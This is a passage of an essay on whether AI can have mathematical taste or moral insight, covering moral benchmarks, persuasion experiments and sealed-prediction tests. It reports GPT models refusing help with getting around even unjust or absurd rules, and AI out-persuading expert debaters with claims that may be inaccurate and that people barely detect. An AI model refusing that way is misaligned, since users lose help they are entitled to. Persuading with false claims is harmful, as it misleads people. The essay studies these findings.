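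Across the dataset, generally more capable models rated critiques more like the experts did, which supports premise 2. But letting models reason at length before answering, which has helped greatly in mathematics, usually did not help here. The models may also have responded partly to style, since the machine-written critiques were disproportionately weak. The title of *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) suggests that ability may not carry over even between scientific tasks.

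### Proofs with moral premises

Some moral philosophy consists of proofs, so a checker can verify part of it. Suppose we accept three principles about populations:

- A population becomes better if everyone in it becomes happier and extra people with lives worth living join it.
- If two populations are the same size, one with more total happiness, shared equally, is better than one with less, shared unequally.
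- If Z is better than Y and Y is better than X, then Z is better than X.

Suppose population X is a million people with a happiness of 100 each, where anything above 0 makes a life worth living. In Y, those people have 101 each, and another 999 million people have 1 each. The first principle implies that Y is better than X. In Z, a billion people have 2 each. Z's total is 2 billion and Y's is 1.1 billion, so Z is better than Y, and therefore better than X. This means that a billion people with lives barely worth living would be better than a million with wonderful ones.

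Lean could verify that the three principles in this argument imply its conclusion, which means nobody can consistently accept all three and reject the conclusion. The proof would not settle whether to give up a principle or accept the conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius proved a stronger theorem of this kind in 2000, and philosophers still disagree about how to respond.

Proofs like this show people what their moral views commit them to, so AI could be very useful here even without moral insight. But it would need something like mathematical taste, because a machine could prove endless contradictions between principles that nobody holds. The hard part is finding a few principles that people hold and would be surprised to see in conflict.

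Mathematicians can often avoid choosing between axioms. *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* points out that they explore what follows both with and without the axiom of choice, the assumption that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. But a government deciding whether to encourage population growth can follow only one option, even though it can study both.

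### Five points of comparison

| | Proof | Mathematical taste | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human opinion | A checker can correct it | Later results can correct some of it | Facts and consistency can correct some of it |
| Expert agreement | Nearly complete on whether a proof is valid | Often close when experts compare simple examples | Closer on arguments than on conclusions |
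| Independent checks | Immediate | Partial, and often decades late | None for the moral claim itself |
| Stakes and interests | Credit for the result | Careers, funding and prestige | Money, power and lives |
| Link to action | None | Guides what to study | Guides what to do |

Models learn both mathematical taste and morality largely from human opinion, so it is hard to tell insight from imitation in either case. A model with real moral insight would presumably disagree with the public sometimes, but disagreement doesn't prove insight. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models differed more from the average moral responses of a sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than the public to the values liberals emphasise and less to those conservatives emphasise. Models from the same company tended to differ from the public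 in similar ways, which suggests that each company's training also affects their views.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on questions where very different ones converge. Their agreement would be good evidence if they reached their views independently. But if they all learned from the same books, they might agree for that reason, like the British and Chinese mathematicians who had all studied Euler's identity.

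Expert agreement in ethics is less different from expert agreement in mathematics than it first appears. Philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is true, but Cooper and colleagues argue that philosophers can often agree on whether an objection to it is relevant or strong. The mathematicians who compared solutions to the cubic equation were also judging arguments, so it might be fairer to compare taste in proofs with taste in moral arguments than with moral verdicts. But someone who judges moral arguments well still has to decide what to do about abortion or eating meat.

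The lack of independent checks is a bigger problem for the analogy, for the reasons McGrath gives. It is made worse by the financial interest that companies training AI have in what their models approve of. Mathematicians have rivalries and careers to protect, but overrating a theorem rarely earns anyone much money. Bad taste also does less harm in mathematics, since a mathematician who chooses a dull problem doesn't stop anyone else from choosing a better one. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, after it has passed tests of its motives, intelligence and philosophical ability, and a moral mistake would then affect nearly everyone.

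### What studies of moral judgment measure

*MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list of points that philosophers think a good analysis should cover. A language model checks whether other models' answers include these points. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%. When two human experts checked a sample of answers, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The experts judged only whether the answers included the points, not whether the answers were right.

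In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written open-ended answers. When three leading models wrote lists for 100 of the dilemmas, they covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers' lists contained. Zhu and Lazar also had models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' points that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. This raised the average score of 13 models' original answers from 70.9 to 89.3.

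So models can name most of the considerations that philosophers name, which is one part of moral reasoning. It is less clear that they weigh them well. The very small Llama 3.2 3B wrote lists that covered 81.2% of the philosophers' content. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Perhaps this kind of reasoning is easy, but the test may also have become too easy to separate good analysis from adequate. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasons for it.

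The philosopher Seth Lazar's lab has also tested whether models' values fit together, as he describes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven options, each better than the last. A ladder might run from saving one person to saving a million. Models then chose between each option and unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose an option over the same alternative more often as the option improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for one that had not gone through the later stages of training.

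Lazar doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. The lab looks for reasonable answers, meaning ones that are well argued and within a socially acceptable range. That standard makes sense for an AI system that has to serve people with different values, but as a test of insight it would probably have failed Benjamin Lay in 1738.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and had a small model argue each one from five ethical perspectives, including Kantian and utilitarian ones. For each dilemma and perspective, the model wrote eight answers, compared every pair for argument quality, and was rewarded based on the results. Its judgments of argument quality were reasonable. On a separate set of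 arguments, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it preferred the same argument whichever came first.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever told the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

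The model became more consistent and decisive, but no better at moral judgment by these measures. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. Larger models might respond differently, and even the fable test only measures agreement with a story's accepted moral. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that rewarding a model for arguments it rates as good need not improve its moral judgment.

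According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that people can consider a model's moral advice as good as a professional ethicist's, or better. The result is impressive, but it measures only how readers judge the advice.

### Winning people over

AI can be extremely persuasive without moral insight, though we might also expect an AI system that had such insight to persuade people, as Lay eventually helped to persuade the Quakers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after a text conversation about it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points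 more than the debaters did.

AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and people's suspicion that their partner had lied was only .05.

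Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI. If a model could do as well for either side of a moral dispute, its success in persuading opponents would tell us nothing about which side was right. This problem could be especially serious in moral disputes, because people can't check the central claim even when they have time to look up the facts.

The effects on action are just as hard to interpret. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, out of a possible pound, while professional canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Success at raising money doesn't show that a fundraiser knows which causes are good, even though many people would call the extra giving a moral improvement.

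It would be better evidence if people changed their minds permanently after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A failure to persuade doesn't show a lack of insight, either. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people might ignore an AI that had found the right answers to moral questions if those answers were very different from what they already believed.

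### Knowing what is right and deciding what to do

A model can also recognise moral reasons without acting on them. Lazar describes a study of how models respond when people ask for help getting around a rule. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was unjust or absurd. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. The lab thinks the refusals come from how companies train the models, not from an inability to recognise what is wrong with the rules.

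Better training might solve that problem, but the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane describes a gap that would remain even if a model knew every moral fact and always acted on its moral beliefs. His *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* starts from pluralism about mathematics, the view that there are many kinds of set-like objects, some of which obey the axiom of choice and some of which don't. On this view, mathematicians who disagree about the axiom may just be talking about different objects. They can say which objects they mean and carry on, as geometers do with flat and curved surfaces.

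Suppose there are several kinds of "ought" as well. In some emergency, we ought to kill one person to save five, but by another standard, "ought-twin", we ought-twin not to kill anyone. Both claims could be objectively true. We could know both and still have to decide whether to kill the person, since we can't both kill and spare them.

Clarke-Doane argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) that the meaning of "ought" doesn't settle whether to follow it rather than "ought-twin". We ought to follow "ought", but we also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin". Nor does it help to say that our word picks out a more fundamental property. He borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and all the foods that one community likes contain the same chemical element. That community's word may pick out a more natural category,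 but this doesn't show that the community has better taste.

A stronger objection is that someone who sincerely concludes that they ought to do something has already settled what to do, so there is no gap. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settled" describes a fact, there is a twin fact about "settled-twin", and we have to choose between them too. If it expresses a commitment, the moral fact was not enough to end the deliberation without that commitment. The first half is less convincing, since someone who asks "I ought to do it, all things considered, but shall I?" may not have finished deciding what they ought to do. *The Normative Pluriverse* also criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge, but offers an improved version.

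Another philosopher, Das, objected that pluralism leaves a practical question in mathematics too, because it doesn't tell us which notion of set to use. Clarke-Doane replies that mathematics is theoretical, while the point of moral inquiry is to act. This is a good reply about proof. But deciding which sets to study is a matter of mathematical taste, and a mathematician could know every theorem about both kinds and still have to decide which to study. In this respect taste is closer to ethics than proof is, although mathematicians can study different sets without putting anyone's life at risk.

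### A sealed test

Since so much depends on later evidence, we could test a machine's mathematical taste by recording its predictions now and checking them later. Suppose researchers collect 2,000 new ideas and ask a model and panels of experts to pick the 400 most likely to be fruitful. An idea counts as fruitful if, within ten years, it plays an essential part in solving a problem posed before the idea appeared. Researchers would keep the lists secret so that the predictions couldn't make an idea popular, and they could publish a digital fingerprint of each list to reveal any later change. Judges who hadn't seen the lists would then decide which ideas had met the standard.

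Imagine that 200 of the ideas prove fruitful, divided like this:

| Picked by | Ideas | Fruitful after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 60 |
| Only the model | 250 | 60 |
| Only the experts | 250 | 20 |
| Neither | 1,350 | 60 |

The model's picks succeed 30% of the time and the experts' 20%, compared with 10% for all the ideas. Where they disagree, the model's picks succeed 24% of the time and the experts' 8%. This would be strong evidence that the model had done more than copy the experts. With only 200 ideas and the same proportions, the model would have six of these successes and the experts two, which could easily be luck.

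Secrecy might not be enough, however. AI now does a lot of mathematics, and other copies of the model might use the ideas on the list without ever seeing it, because they share the same preferences. Researchers could also count only problems solved by people or unrelated AI systems. Even then, the test would measure only fruitfulness, so a model could do very well with no sense of which proofs are beautiful.

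For a moral version, researchers could seal a model's views on disputed questions in 2026 and open them in 2076. Suppose the model had said that factory farming was a grave wrong, and most people agreed by 2076. The researchers could show that the model had predicted public opinion, and perhaps that its claims about what animals feel had held up. Records of the debate might also show that people changed their minds for the reasons the model gave.

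A moral realist would need a further reason to think that opinion in 2076 was more likely to be correct, because cheap artificial meat, for instance, might have made factory farming easy to condemn. If people had instead become more comfortable with factory farming, the realist could say they had made a moral mistake. The test could therefore make a realist more or less confident in the model's judgment, but it couldn't settle whether the model was right.

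For an anti-realist, later opinion couldn't show that the model had identified a moral fact early, because there would be no such fact. But some anti-realists think a moral view is better justified if people would accept it after learning more and making their views consistent. The test would come closer to measuring what these anti-realists care about. Bentham's Bulldog makes the related point that moral truths would be easier for AI to find if they depended on what we would value under certain conditions. The anti-realist would still have to show that people had changed their minds by reflecting, and not just because AI had persuaded them over fifty years of conversation.

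Researchers could try a rough version now by training a model only on texts written before 1738 and asking it about slavery. If the model condemned slavery, which most of those texts accepted, it would have done more than repeat the majority's opinion. But it could have copied earlier Quaker protests, which the texts would include, and the researchers would be judging its answer by their own moral views.
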